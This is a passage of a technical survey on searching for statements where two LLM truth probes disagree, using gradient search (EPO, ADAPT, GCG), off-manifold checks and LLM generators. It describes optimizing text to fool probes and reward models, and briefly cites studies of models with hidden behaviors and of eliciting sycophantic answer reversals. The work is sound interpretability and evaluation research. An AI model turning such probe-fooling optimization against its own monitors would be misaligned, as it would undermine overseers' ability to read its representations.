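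| Score | Perplexity | Text |
|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
| 0.97 | 91 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your |
| 3.24 | 208 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 4.57 | 6,718 | canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The |

For comparison, Thompson and colleagues found that 12-token stretches of ordinary text had an average cross-entropy of 3.7, a perplexity of about 40. They treated text with a cross-entropy below 6, a perplexity of about 400, as reasonably close to ordinary text. The text with a perplexity of 208 is below that threshold, but it isn't a sentence that could be true or false.

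The EPO experiment most relevant to truth probes used random directions in the activations. A linear probe also reads a single direction, so the results are a rough guide to how far a search can push a probe's score. The experiment compared EPO with scanning 100 million tokens of existing text, using 50 directions at each of seven layers. EPO reached higher scores than the scan when any text was allowed, but slightly lower scores when its texts had to have a cross-entropy below 6. EPO also had less effect in the middle layers, where truth probes tend to work well.

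The advantage over mining may therefore be small if the text has to be fluent, but it could be larger for rare combinations of features. For a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example", EPO found texts that were about as fluent as ordinary text and activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 500 million tokens. Opposite answers from two similar probes are also a rare combination, but nobody has tested whether EPO finds them more easily than mining does.

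EPO's results also depend heavily on the sentence it starts from. In 60 runs on that neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. One failed run is weak evidence that two probes never disagree, so a researcher should run the search from many different sentences.

### ContextBench and ADAPT

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tasks for comparing searches of this kind. In 205 of them, the target is a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many directions, each ideally standing for one concept. Another 500 tasks use short stories, where the search rewrites one sentence to make a different word likely later in the story.

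Graham and colleagues also developed two variants of EPO to help it keep making progress when no single replacement improves the text. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist prompts GPT-4o, a language model, to write new versions of the current texts. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the score, along with some random ones, and uses another language model to fill in the rest.

The comparison included only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. On the 102 features from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, EPO-Inpainting beat standard EPO on 60% of features and EPO-Assist beat it on 57%. EPO-Inpainting beat the strongest examples from existing text on 96.9% of features, and beat GPT-4o working alone, with a description of the feature and examples, on 98.6%.

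However, the fluency limit was loose. A cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100, so even the last text in the table above would pass, though the two papers measured fluency with different models. On a sample of texts, people's fluency ratings agreed closely with cross-entropy (a correlation of 0.94). This supports using the measure, but not setting the limit so high.

On the stories, by contrast, GPT-4o was given the target word and beat standard EPO 87.5% of the time, so a language model may work better when the goal is easy to put into words. EPO also took shortcuts, inserting the target word itself in eight of a sample of 20 stories. In a story about a healthcare plan, where "rash" should have meant "hasty", it added text about shingles and fever that brought out the medical meaning. A search against truth probes might take similar shortcuts by adding "supposedly" or "it is a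 myth that".

ADAPT builds its starting texts by repeatedly adding tokens with high probability under the model, then randomly alternates between using gradients and using the model's own predictions to propose replacements. It also keeps groups of texts separate so that small variations on one text don't dominate the search. Cardoso and colleagues tested it on 486 sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, EPO on 78.6%, and BEAST, a search that only adds likely tokens, on 84.0%.

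In Cardoso and colleagues' tests, GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of features, but in ContextBench, EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two papers scored the results. Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency, while ContextBench excluded texts outside its fluency range, which ruled out most of GCG's.

Cardoso and colleagues also had three people, one of them an author, rate optimized texts for 60 features. For each feature, the raters saw an explanation, some natural examples, and one text each from ADAPT, GCG and GCG with a fluency penalty. A rating of 1 meant no discernible pattern, and 5 meant an obvious pattern that matched the examples. ADAPT's texts got significantly higher ratings than the others. The fluency penalty made no significant difference to GCG's ratings. GCG texts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (correlation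 0.65).

These ratings show that people could often recognize the intended feature in an optimized text. But the raters already knew what the feature was, and they were not judging whether the text made sense as a sentence. When ADAPT targeted features for Marvel films and magnets together, it produced "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". Both features are easy to recognize there, but nobody could label that text true or false.

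For such pairs of features, ADAPT combined the activations f_i and f_j in a way that rewards balance:

(f_i^0.1 + f_j^0.1)^10

Activations of 5 and 5 give 5,120, while 10 and 0 give 10. This serves the same purpose as the minimum but doesn't work for negative numbers, so the minimum suits probes better. Some pairs of features could not be active together, and some pairs of probes may likewise never firmly disagree.

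### Applying the search to truth probes

No published experiment appears to have optimized text against two truth probes. Jayabahu and the other researchers who have made such probes disagree used contexts they designed themselves. In the closest experiment, Graham and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognize texts suggesting that a model is being audited. EPO produced texts much closer to the intended kind when it targeted this probe than when it targeted the model's output. So gradient search can raise a single probe's score while keeping the text roughly on topic, but raising one probe's score while lowering another's may be much harder when the two usually agree.

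This example uses invented numbers. Probe A tracks truth, probe B tracks what is widely believed, and the goal is to find a statement that A classifies as true and B as false. The search starts from "Venus is hotter than Neptune", with λ = 0.5.

| Text | s_A | s_B | min(s_A, −s_B) | Log-probability per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus is hotter than Neptune. | 3.5 | 3.2 | −3.2 | −3.0 | −4.7 |
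| Venus is colder than Neptune. | −3.4 | −3.1 | −3.4 | −3.2 | −5.0 |
| Venus is hotter than Earth. | 3.6 | 2.8 | −2.8 | −2.6 | −4.1 |
| Venus is hotter than Mercury. | 2.9 | −2.4 | 2.4 | −2.8 | 1.0 |
| Venus is hotter than }). | 4.4 | −3.9 | 3.9 | −8.6 | −0.4 |

Without the fluency term, the search would return the meaningless last line. With it, the search returns "Venus is hotter than Mercury", which scores 0.95 on A and 0.08 on B after the sigmoid. Venus is hotter because its thick atmosphere traps heat, though many people would guess Mercury because it is closer to the Sun. A person who looks up the temperatures will label the statement true, which favors A.

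With the probes' roles swapped, the ideal result would be "Mercury is hotter than Venus", which is false but sounds right. A search that replaces one word at a time can't directly swap the planets in "Venus is hotter than Mercury", because it would have to pass through "Mercury is hotter than Mercury" or "Venus is hotter than Venus". Both probes would probably classify these as false. The search could reach the ideal result in one step from "Mercury is hotter than Neptune", which is another reason to try many starting sentences.

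The fluency term can also push the search away from texts on which the probes disagree. If B tracks how likely a text is, a statement that A classifies as true and B classifies as false must be unlikely, so the fluency term penalizes it. ADAPT has an option to penalize a text only when its cross-entropy exceeds a chosen threshold, which a researcher could set to exclude gibberish but allow surprising facts.

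A fluent text may still be neither true nor false. Examples are the question "Is Venus hotter than Mercury?" and the sentence "She is taller than him" when nothing identifies the two people. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the labels "true", "false" and "neither", and a search for disagreement cases should discard every text in the third category. Two probes may give such a text opposite scores, but neither answer is right, so the text can't be used to tell which probe is more accurate.

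The safest way to meet this requirement is to limit what the search can change. In the example, the search could choose X and Y from a list of planets and leave the rest of "X is hotter than Y." unchanged, including the final full stop, where researchers usually record the activations. Every result would then have a definite answer, as long as a simple rule prevents X and Y from being the same planet. However, the search could only find disagreements that fit this form.

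A freer search could change any word, using a language model to reject texts that are not clear statements and a person to check the rest. The model should reject texts during the search, because if it does so only at the end, the best-scoring texts may all be unusable. Even a clear statement found this way may get its scores from the rare tokens and unusual activations typical of optimized prompts rather than from its meaning.

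## Does an optimized input show a real difference in meaning?

Suppose a search returns a text that probe A scores as true and probe B scores as false. The probes may track different properties, such as truth and common belief, that differ on this text. But two probes that track the same feature can also give opposite answers. Natural activations hardly vary in some directions, so a probe's weights in those directions barely affect its scores on natural text, and fitting leaves them almost undetermined. An optimizer can push the activations so far along one of these directions that those weights determine the answer. The resulting input is off-manifold, so labeling it true or false gives little evidence about what either probe tracks on ordinary text.

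### Two probes in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations are just two numbers, both zero on average. Over natural text, the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 0.01, and they vary independently. Probe A has weights (1, 0), probe B has weights (1, 5), and neither has a bias.

The ordinary cosine between the probes is 1/√26 = 0.20, which makes them look quite different. The Mahalanobis cosine weights each axis by its variance, here 1 and 0.0001:

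1 / √(1 + 25 × 0.0001) = 0.9988

If the activations are Gaussian, the arccos formula implies that the probes give opposite answers on about 1.6% of natural points, nearly all of them close to the dividing line.

| Activations | Score of A | Score of B | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.01) | 1.00 | 1.05 | Ordinary |
| (0.02, −0.01) | 0.02 | −0.03 | Ordinary, near the dividing line |
| (1.00, −0.30) | 1.00 | −0.50 | 30 standard deviations out on the second axis |

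The bottom row shows the kind of input an optimizer searches for. Moving 30 standard deviations along the second axis lowers B's score by 1.5 and leaves A's score unchanged, so B classifies as false a point that A scores as clearly true. The distance moved is only 0.3, less than a third of a standard deviation on the first axis. Natural text would essentially never produce such a case, because for the two scores to be on opposite sides of zero and each at least 0.5 away from it, the value on the second axis has to be at least 20 standard deviations from its average.

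For this problem, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) measures a probe's mass on an axis, which is the probe's squared weight on that axis divided by the sum of all its squared weights. Probe B has 96% of its mass on the second axis, but that axis accounts for only 0.25% of the variance in the probe's scores on natural text. The paper calls large weight on a direction "dead weight" if the model itself doesn't use that direction, meaning that swapping the direction's values between two inputs hardly changes the model's output.

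Large weights of this kind are easy to get. *Probing the Probes* (2025) fitted logistic regression without regularization (a penalty on large weights) to 148 concepts, and every probe classified all of its training examples correctly. The activations had far more dimensions than there were examples, so many different sets of weights would have fit perfectly. A penalty equal to the sum of squared weights would be 26 for probe B and only 1 for probe A, although their scores are nearly identical. Regularizing both probes before the search is therefore a simple precaution.

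A direction can carry information about truth without helping the model answer truthfully, so discarding every direction that doesn't improve the model's answers would go too far. Ying and colleagues pushed the activations of an 8B Llama model along various truth directions while it answered factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth mostly increased the model's preference for correct answers, but the general truth direction slightly reduced it.

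### Odd text that works like ordinary text

A text search chooses tokens and can't set activations directly, so perhaps no text reaches the point (1.00, −0.30). But strange strings can have surprisingly precise effects on a model. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary prompts and had Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, write 100 replies to each. For each prompt, they then used GCG to find a string that made the same replies as probable as possible. They measured the mismatch with the KL divergence, which here is the average fall in the replies' log-probability when the string replaces the original prompt.

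For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a jumble of word fragments ending in "of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, guessing the prompt from the replies, wrote "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which is readable and means almost the same as the original but had a divergence of 16.3. When the search started from GPT-4's guesses, it improved on them for 92% of the prompts.

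The strings also worked on other models. With GPT-4 as the judge, 75 of the 100 strings got the top rating on Gemini Pro and 36 did on Claude 3 Haiku. Two probes might therefore give opposite answers on the same odd string in a second model, but this would not show that the string means anything.

Melamed and colleagues added a fluency penalty to the search. The strings became more fluent and contained fewer strange tokens, but they matched the original prompts less well. The search without the penalty did better on 70% of prompts. Limiting the vocabulary to common English tokens didn't significantly improve the match either.

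Part of the problem is where the search starts. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that would make a small Llama model give a chosen answer. Starting from random tokens, GCG produced strings like "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" even with a fluency penalty. GCG did much better when it started from a question written by a second model, which they had trained to generate questions from answers.

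Their own method samples texts instead of always taking the best edit. It proposes a random edit, then accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on how likely the question and answer are together. A language-model judge rated its questions the most plausible in 329 of 371 comparisons with three methods that started from random tokens. For two truth probes, the equivalent would be to sample texts in proportion to

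p(x) · exp(β · min(s_A(x), −s_B(x)))

where β sets how strongly the search favors disagreement. Suppose an edit makes a text 100 times less probable and doesn't change either score. If the reverse edit is equally likely to be proposed, the sampler accepts this one only 1% of the time.

Readable text can still have the wrong meaning. For the answer "Sebastian Vettel", the sampler produced "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century", but the original question asked who won the 2018 French Grand Prix. The people who rated ADAPT's texts could often recognize a feature even in a string that wasn't a sentence.

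### Truth is harder to read from unfamiliar text

A disagreement on odd text is also less informative because the model may represent truth poorly on such text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, reordering the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish. They fitted new probes on each altered version, so the results don't depend on how well an old probe transfers to new text.

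Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple unaltered statements, but their AUROC fell as the text became less probable under the model. The same decline occurred on questions that the model answered correctly and in other models. It was steepest in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested, and very slight in Gemma-3 4B.

This makes any label on such text weaker evidence. Suppose the truth-tracking probe is right on 95% of readable disagreement cases but only 60% of odd ones. A correct label then multiplies the odds that the probe it matches is the truth-tracking one by 19 on a readable case, but by only 1.5 on an odd one. The 60% is only an illustration, because Haller and colleagues measured averages over whole datasets.

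### Rewording and translating the case

The easiest test is to paraphrase the input and score it again. "Venus is hotter than Mercury" can become "Mercury is cooler than Venus" or "Of the two planets, Venus has the higher temperature". If probe A still scores every version as true and probe B scores them all as false, odd wording in the original probably didn't cause the disagreement. Someone has to check that each paraphrase keeps the meaning.

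It also helps to delete tokens one at a time. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied ten-token strings that made a model produce a particular continuation. They could shorten 73.2% of the strings without changing the continuation, but replacing the last token almost always changed it. Truth probes usually read the activations at the last token, so a disagreement between probes that disappears when the final punctuation changes is suspect.

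Rewording can miss an artifact if every version keeps the feature that causes it, such as a rare name. It can also lead us to reject a real split. Haller and colleagues found that translation lowered the AUROC even though it didn't make the text less probable under the model. So a split may disappear in French because the model represents truth less clearly there. The general direction that Bürger and colleagues found also worked on German, so translation doesn't always have this effect.

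### Refitting the probes

If B's weight on the second axis is an accident of its training sample, new samples should give different weights. Suppose a researcher refits B on three new samples and gets the weights (1, 3), (1, 0) and (1, −4). At the point (1.00, −0.30), the refitted probes give scores of 0.1, 1.0 and 2.2. None of these scores means "false", so the original disagreement came from one particular fit. Each refit needs new statements of the same kind as the old ones, because repeating a regression on the same data usually gives the same weights.

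The refitted probes must still be the same candidate as the original. In the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, changing only the random starting weights produced some CCS probes that tracked Alice's errors and others that did not. The researcher should therefore compare only the refitted probes whose verdicts on natural statements agree with the original's.

A split can survive every refit and still be an artifact if all the training samples share a quirk. For example, if every true training sentence is slightly longer than its false partner, each fit may depend slightly on length. A real difference between the probes can also look unstable if it depends on a feature that only a few training statements contain, because many samples will leave those statements out.

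### Checking the range of the activations

A researcher can also measure how far the activations h lie from the natural average μ, counting each direction in its own standard deviations. This is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √[(h − μ) · Σ⁻¹(h − μ)]

For the optimized point in the example, D is √(1² + 30²) ≈ 30, while natural points in two dimensions rarely exceed 4. The same shift is harder to see in a real model. With 4,096 Gaussian dimensions, natural points have a D of about 64, give or take 0.7. A shift of 30 standard deviations along one axis raises D to about 71, which stands out, but a shift of 5 raises it only to 64.2.

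The gap between the two scores is therefore worth checking separately. On natural text in the example, s_A − s_B has a standard deviation of 0.05. At the optimized point the gap is 1.5, or 30 standard deviations. Real activations aren't Gaussian, so the fair comparison is with natural statements that weren't used to estimate μ and Σ. Estimating Σ also takes many more statements than there are dimensions, because the directions with the least variation are the hardest to measure.

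Another option is to train a classifier to tell optimized text from natural text by its activations. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* did this with high accuracy, using only a few of the activations at the last token. But the optimized prompts led the models to produce outputs similar to those from the natural prompts. When the researchers set the activations that best separated the two kinds of prompt to zero, performance usually dropped about as much on natural prompts as on optimized ones. Unusual activations are a warning sign, but they don't prove that the model handles the text in an unusual way.

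### Looking for natural neighbors

The most useful test is to search the pool for natural statements that resemble the optimized input and see whether the probes disagree on them too. For "Venus is hotter than Mercury", these might be other surprising facts about the planets, such as "A day on Jupiter is shorter than a day on Earth". If the probes disagree in the same way on most of these statements, the researcher can label them and no longer needs the optimized text.

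In the two-dimensional example, the natural points nearest to (1.00, −0.30) have a first coordinate near 1 and a second between about −0.03 and 0. The two probes no longer disagree at these points, since both score them as true.

The weakness of this test is the choice of neighbors. Statements with similar activations tend to share a topic, but the property that separates the probes may be unrelated to topic. For example, the nearest neighbors of the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon may be facts about the wall's length and age. Those facts are both true and commonly believed, so a real difference between the probes would look like an artifact. Other popular misconceptions would be better neighbors, but choosing them requires guessing what the probes track.

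### Searching only among a generator's outputs

A researcher can prevent the search from producing unnatural inputs instead of testing each case afterwards. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) did this with images of faces in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*. Their search could change only the 398 numbers that control a face's shape and coloring in a 3D face generator, not the pixels directly. Each number had to stay within two standard deviations of the average, so every image was recognizably a face.

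They compared six neural networks with the same architecture but different training:

- one classified objects in photographs
- one identified people in photographs, and another identified synthetic faces
- one compressed and reconstructed photographs of faces, and another did the same with synthetic faces
- one performed inverse rendering, which means recovering the generator's settings from an image

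Each network uses the distance between its activations for two faces to predict how different the faces should look. The search chose pairs of faces so that, if any one of the networks matched human perception, the other networks would predict people's answers badly.

Ninety people took part, 30 for each of three sets of faces. In each trial they arranged six pairs of faces on a scale from "identical" to "maximally different". One set was random, another covered a planned range of differences, and the third was optimized. No network was clearly best on the random or planned set. On the planned set, people agreed closely with each other, and all six networks predicted their answers almost as well as possible. On the optimized set, the inverse-rendering network predicted people's answers significantly better than the other five did. It also did better on a second optimized set, made by starting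 the search from different faces.

The replication makes it unlikely that the result was an accident of one search, but it can't remove a bias that comes from the generator. The winning network had learned to recover the settings of the same generator that produced the test faces, and Golan and colleagues acknowledge that this favored it. They planned to repeat the comparison with other generators. The equivalent for truth probes would be fitting a probe on one generator's sentences and then testing it on sentences from the same generator.

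Limiting each setting separately also allows some unusual faces. A typical face from this generator is about 20 standard deviations (√398) from the average face, counting all the settings together. A face with every setting at its limit of two standard deviations is about 40 away, so the combination is outside the normal range even though each setting is within it. The equivalent for text is a sentence in which every word is fairly likely but the whole is bizarre.

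Like a sentence template, a text search that may add only likely tokens rules out gibberish, but it also misses any disagreement between the probes that occurs only on sentences it can't produce.

### What an unnatural case can reveal

An unnatural input can also expose a real difference that does not show up in ordinary data. Two properties that nearly always occur together in natural text will look the same until an input separates them, and that input may be very unusual. In the digit experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, for example, images that no camera would produce revealed differences between classifiers that ordinary digits had not.

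The two-dimensional example allows for this too. Suppose the second axis, which so far has carried only noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, is instead a feature that equals −1 for one natural statement in 10,000 and 0 for the rest. Its standard deviation is still 0.01, and the Mahalanobis cosine is still 0.9988. When the first number is 1 and the rare feature is present, A scores 1 and B scores −4, so the probes firmly disagree on natural text. That text lies 100 standard deviations from the average, so a range check would reject exactly the statements that distinguish the probes.

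A researcher can tell Gaussian noise from the rare feature without labels by sorting a large pool of statements along the suspicious direction. If the direction carries noise, perhaps one statement in a million will be more than five standard deviations out. If it carries the feature, about 100 in a million will be far beyond that, and reading them may show what they have in common. The pool has to be large and varied enough to contain the feature, so finding nothing in 10,000 encyclopedia sentences would prove little.

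Text that looks like gibberish can still have content that models can use. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for scrambled strings from which a model could reconstruct an ordinary passage, then gave several models the strings and asked questions about the passages. The models' accuracy was 82.0% of their accuracy with normal text on made-up facts about things that don't exist, and 61.6% on simple arithmetic stories. GPT-4o, which was not used in the search, answered 88% of the questions about made-up facts correctly, compared with 61% when the words were just shuffled and mixed with symbols.

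Duan and colleagues selected their strings for carrying a particular meaning, which a search against two probes doesn't do. But when the probes disagree on a garbled input, it takes little effort to ask a language model to rewrite it as a plain sentence and then score that sentence with both probes. If they still disagree, a person can label the sentence.

Off-manifold failures also matter in their own right when a developer uses a probe's score as a training reward. Training then searches for whatever raises the score, and it may find the same neglected directions that the text optimizer found. A probe that an odd string can fool is worse for this use, even if it has never made a mistake on natural text.

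## Can a language model write the statements that split two probes?

A language model writes readable sentences by default, whereas gradient search changes one token at a time and often returns something that isn't a sentence. A researcher can therefore have a language model generate candidate statements, score them with both probes, and keep those that get firm opposite answers. Prompting the generator with a guess about how the probes differ takes the least effort. Returning the scores to the generator in a loop takes more, but lets it build on its best statements. Training the generator with the scores as a reward takes the most. Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these methods on two truth probes. The closest evidence comes from generators used to find errors in models or disagreements among them.

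### Prompting with a guess

Suppose a researcher suspects that probe A tracks truth and probe B tracks common belief. She can ask a language model for 200 true statements that most people would call false, and 200 false ones that most people would call true. If she suspects instead that B tracks the prescribed answer, as in Jayabahu's game, she can ask for short scenes in which a speaker has orders to answer wrongly. A prompted model also wrote the era-believed statements.

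She needs a comparison batch of ordinary statements on the same topics. If the probes disagree on 60 of the 400 targeted statements and 5 of 400 ordinary ones, the guess is probably at least partly right. If they instead disagree on 55 of the ordinary ones, the guess has little support.

Ethan Perez and colleagues helped make model-written tests common in 2022 with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Checking such tests is harder than producing them. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), five crowdworkers rated each model-written scenario, but their ratings were poor enough that the researchers tried using models as raters instead. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned mostly on the crowdworkers' ratings also did poorly, probably in part because those ratings were noisy.

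Generators have improved since then. Human reviewers for *YourBench* (2025) judged about 85% of the model-written questions valid after automatic filtering. But the invalid 15% can make up a much larger share of the statements on which two probes disagree. Suppose 60 of 400 statements are unclear, and the probes disagree on 40% of the unclear statements and 5% of the clear ones. That gives 24 unclear disagreements and 17 clear ones, so more than half of the disagreements are useless.

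Some generators write clear questions that are too similar to each other. *YourBench* found this problem in o3-mini's questions, whereas Qwen2.5 32B's were more varied but slightly less often valid. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), most models' questions were about as varied as human ones, but GPT-4.1's were clearer and less varied.

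Reading a batch may not reveal either problem. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) compared two models that wrote economic scenarios. One always got its arithmetic right but stayed close to the severity suggested in the prompt. The other's scenarios varied four to seven times as much, but 89.5% of them contained numbers that contradicted each other. The researchers found both faults by computing statistics over the whole batch, and thought an analyst reading the scenarios would have missed them.

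### Requests that divide twelve models

The largest search of this kind compared whole models instead of probes. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for gaps and contradictions in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Their procedure had five steps:

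1. Draw 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "task adherence" and "business optimization".
2. Have one of three language models write a user request that brings the two values into conflict, then write two more versions, each slanted towards one of the values. This produced over 410,000 usable requests.
3. Collect answers from twelve models and place each answer on a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it).
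4. Keep a request if the standard deviation of the twelve scores is at least 1.5 for either value.
5. Remove near-duplicates, giving preference to requests with more disagreement.

A standard deviation can't be more than half the range, so the cutoff in step 4 guarantees that at least two answers are three or more points apart. After step 5, 43,960 requests remained.

The disagreements helped locate problems in the specification. Zhang and colleagues had three other model runs judge whether five OpenAI models had complied with OpenAI's specification. The judges found no clearly compliant answer 9.7% of the time on the requests that divided the five models most, and 0.7% of the time on those that divided them least.

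The same filter could work on a list of probes, because more even splits have a higher standard deviation. If eight probes each score a statement either 0.95 or 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.45 for a four-four split and 0.30 for a seven-one split. The researcher would still have to apply the margin test. She would also need a different prompt, because a statement meant to choose between truth probes must have a right answer that somebody can look up, and a conflict between two values may not have a right answer.

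### Returning the scores

Prompting alone gives a generator no feedback on which of its statements worked. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, added this feedback in a tool called AdaTest. A person starts with a few test sentences on one topic. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, usually placing last the ones that came closest to causing an error, because the end of the prompt has the most influence. GPT-3 writes many more, and the tested model scores them all. The person reviews only the top few and throws out any that are invalid. The valid ones can go into the next prompt.

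One user was looking for negative restaurant comments that a classifier would call positive. "This is not good" got a positive score of 0. In later rounds, "I didn't think the pizza was any good" got 0.28, a version about Thai escargot got 0.6, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" got 0.94. The classifier was right about the early sentences, but the user could tell from their scores which variations to try next.

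Ten experts found about five times as many errors per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool based on templates. Twenty-four people with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with an interactive tool that made no suggestions. This group always used the simpler tool first, so practice may explain some of the gain, though Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated its effect at a factor of 2.5 at most.

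For two probes, the loop would rank statements by min(s_A, −s_B) and return the top ones with both scores. The user's job would also be easier than in AdaTest, where she has to know the right answer to recognize an error. Here she only has to check that each statement is clear, and the correct labels can be added after the search.

The main risk is that each round's statements will closely resemble the last round's. AdaTest reduces this risk by choosing its examples partly for variety and partly at random. A researcher could also run separate loops that start from different topics.

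A newer version leaves more of the work to an agent, a language model that can use tools. In *AuditBench* (2026), an agent investigates a model with a hidden behavior. The agent can give a plain-language hint to a second model, which writes varied prompts, and it gets back every prompt with the investigated model's response. Other tools read the investigated model's activations. An agent with access to two probes could work the same way, guessing which statements split them, testing the guess on a batch and revising it.

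### Editing real sentences

An older method, from active learning, edits existing sentences instead of writing new ones. In active learning, a membership query is an example that the learner makes up and asks someone to label. An early attempt blended pairs of handwritten digit images, and the results were often unrecognizable. Zarecki and Markovitch (2018), in *Textual Membership Queries*, kept their examples readable by editing real sentences. They replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with closely related words and kept only the replacements that preserved the sentence's grammatical structure. They made about four replacements in a row, searching for sentences on which the current classifier was least certain.

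Across five datasets, classifiers trained on guided edits of ten labeled sentences did better than classifiers trained on synonym replacements. Guided edits also changed a sentence's correct label more often than random edits did. For truth probes, the search could look for disagreement between probes instead of uncertainty, and each result would be a close variant of a known fact.

However, these experiments simulated the labeler with a classifier trained on the full dataset, which was 86% to 95% accurate on real sentences. A classifier labels every sentence, even one that a person would find meaningless, so the experiments don't show how many of the edited sentences people could have labeled. Small edits can easily produce nonsense. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) traces the question "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" to a worker who had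 changed "is" to "isn't".

### Training a generator

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several texts, each text gets a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained generators to write a prompt x that makes a target model produce a chosen response y. They maximized

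average log p(y | x) + β₁ · entropy − β₂ · cross-entropy

The left-hand term is higher when the prompt makes the response more likely. The entropy term rewards a generator that spreads its probability over many prompts, and the cross-entropy term penalizes prompts to which the target model assigns low probability.

Li and colleagues first trained the generator on ordinary prompts and the target model's responses to them, teaching it to write a prompt that would produce a given response. They then trained it on pairs of its own prompts, with the more successful prompt in each pair marked as better. In later rounds, they penalized prompts that the generators from earlier rounds were likely to write.

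In one experiment, the generators wrote prompts meant to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct support each of 3,600 wrong question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA. With 25 attempts per pair, the generator succeeded on 81.7% of pairs after the initial training and 85.2% after all the rounds. Most of the success therefore came from the initial training, which took the least compute, and from the large number of attempts. Pooling 75 attempts per pair from three rounds raised the figure to 93%, which suggests that different rounds had found different approaches.

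These figures depend on judgments by the same Llama model. In one example that Li and colleagues present as a success, a user claims to be turning into a vampire, and the model plays along and describes an enzyme in vampire saliva. Most readers would call this fiction rather than a false belief about vampires.

### A reward for splitting two probes

A reward for truth probes can combine the disagreement margin with a check for clear statements and a penalty for repetition. Let d(x) be min(s_A(x), −s_B(x)), limited to the range from −3 to 3. Let r(x) be the similarity in meaning, from 0 to 1, between x and the closest statement found so far. The reward is then

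R(x) = d(x) − 3r(x) if x is a clear statement

R(x) = −7 otherwise

A clear statement scores at least −6, so an unclear text always scores lower. In this invented example, probe A tracks truth and probe B tracks common belief. The researcher adds the top statement to the collection before scoring the others.

| Text | s_A | s_B | d | r | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome is farther north than New York. | 2.6 | −2.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
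| Rome lies to the north of New York's latitude. | 2.7 | −2.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Paris is in France. | 3.9 | 3.5 | −3.0 | 0.1 | −3.3 |
| Is New York farther north than Rome? | 4.1 | −3.8 | 3.0 | 0.6 | −7.0 |

If the reward didn't include the disagreement margin, the generator would write clear, varied statements on which the probes agree, such as "Paris is in France." Without the upper limit of 3, the generator could increase its reward by pushing the scores higher, which encourages strange text, even though a score of 3 already corresponds to a probability of 0.95.

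Without a check for clarity, the question in the bottom row would earn 1.2, more than the clear statements in the two rows above it. Learned scores can also favor meaningless text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), models trained to rate responses gave deliberately scrambled text higher scores than meaningful answers. The model that checks clarity should decide only whether a careful reader could call the text true or false. If it also judged which probe's answer was right, its mistakes would affect the training.

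Without the repetition penalty, the generator could earn 2.3 points each time it reworded the fact about Rome. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, optimizing for success alone reduced the entropy of the generator's prompts from 0.897 to 0.400, and many of the prompts were just requests for the model to repeat the target text. Combining four rounds with penalties for earlier prompts raised the entropy to 1.432. The best of several prompts from this combined generator also worked better than the best from the single round.

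A statement can easily avoid a penalty based on shared words and still repeat an earlier idea. "Reno is farther west than Los Angeles" shares few words with the fact about Rome, but both are true and contradict many people's mental maps. The similarity score should therefore compare meaning and sentence form, and the researcher should still read the results to see whether they are all variations on one idea.

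The generator also needs some successes to learn from. Suppose one statement in 1,000 is a firm disagreement, and the reward is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. If the generator writes eight statements at a time, over 99% of the groups will get eight zeros, so training has nothing to reinforce. The margin d(x) varies even among statements on which the probes agree, so it can guide training before the generator finds its first firm disagreement. Starting from statements that prompting or the loop has already found would also help.

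### What training adds

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared prompted and trained generators on a task close to the conflict between truth and the expected answer. In this task, a model has answered a question correctly, and the generator plays a user who wrongly objects. The generator succeeds if the model takes back its answer. The generators were versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and each was tested against five other models.

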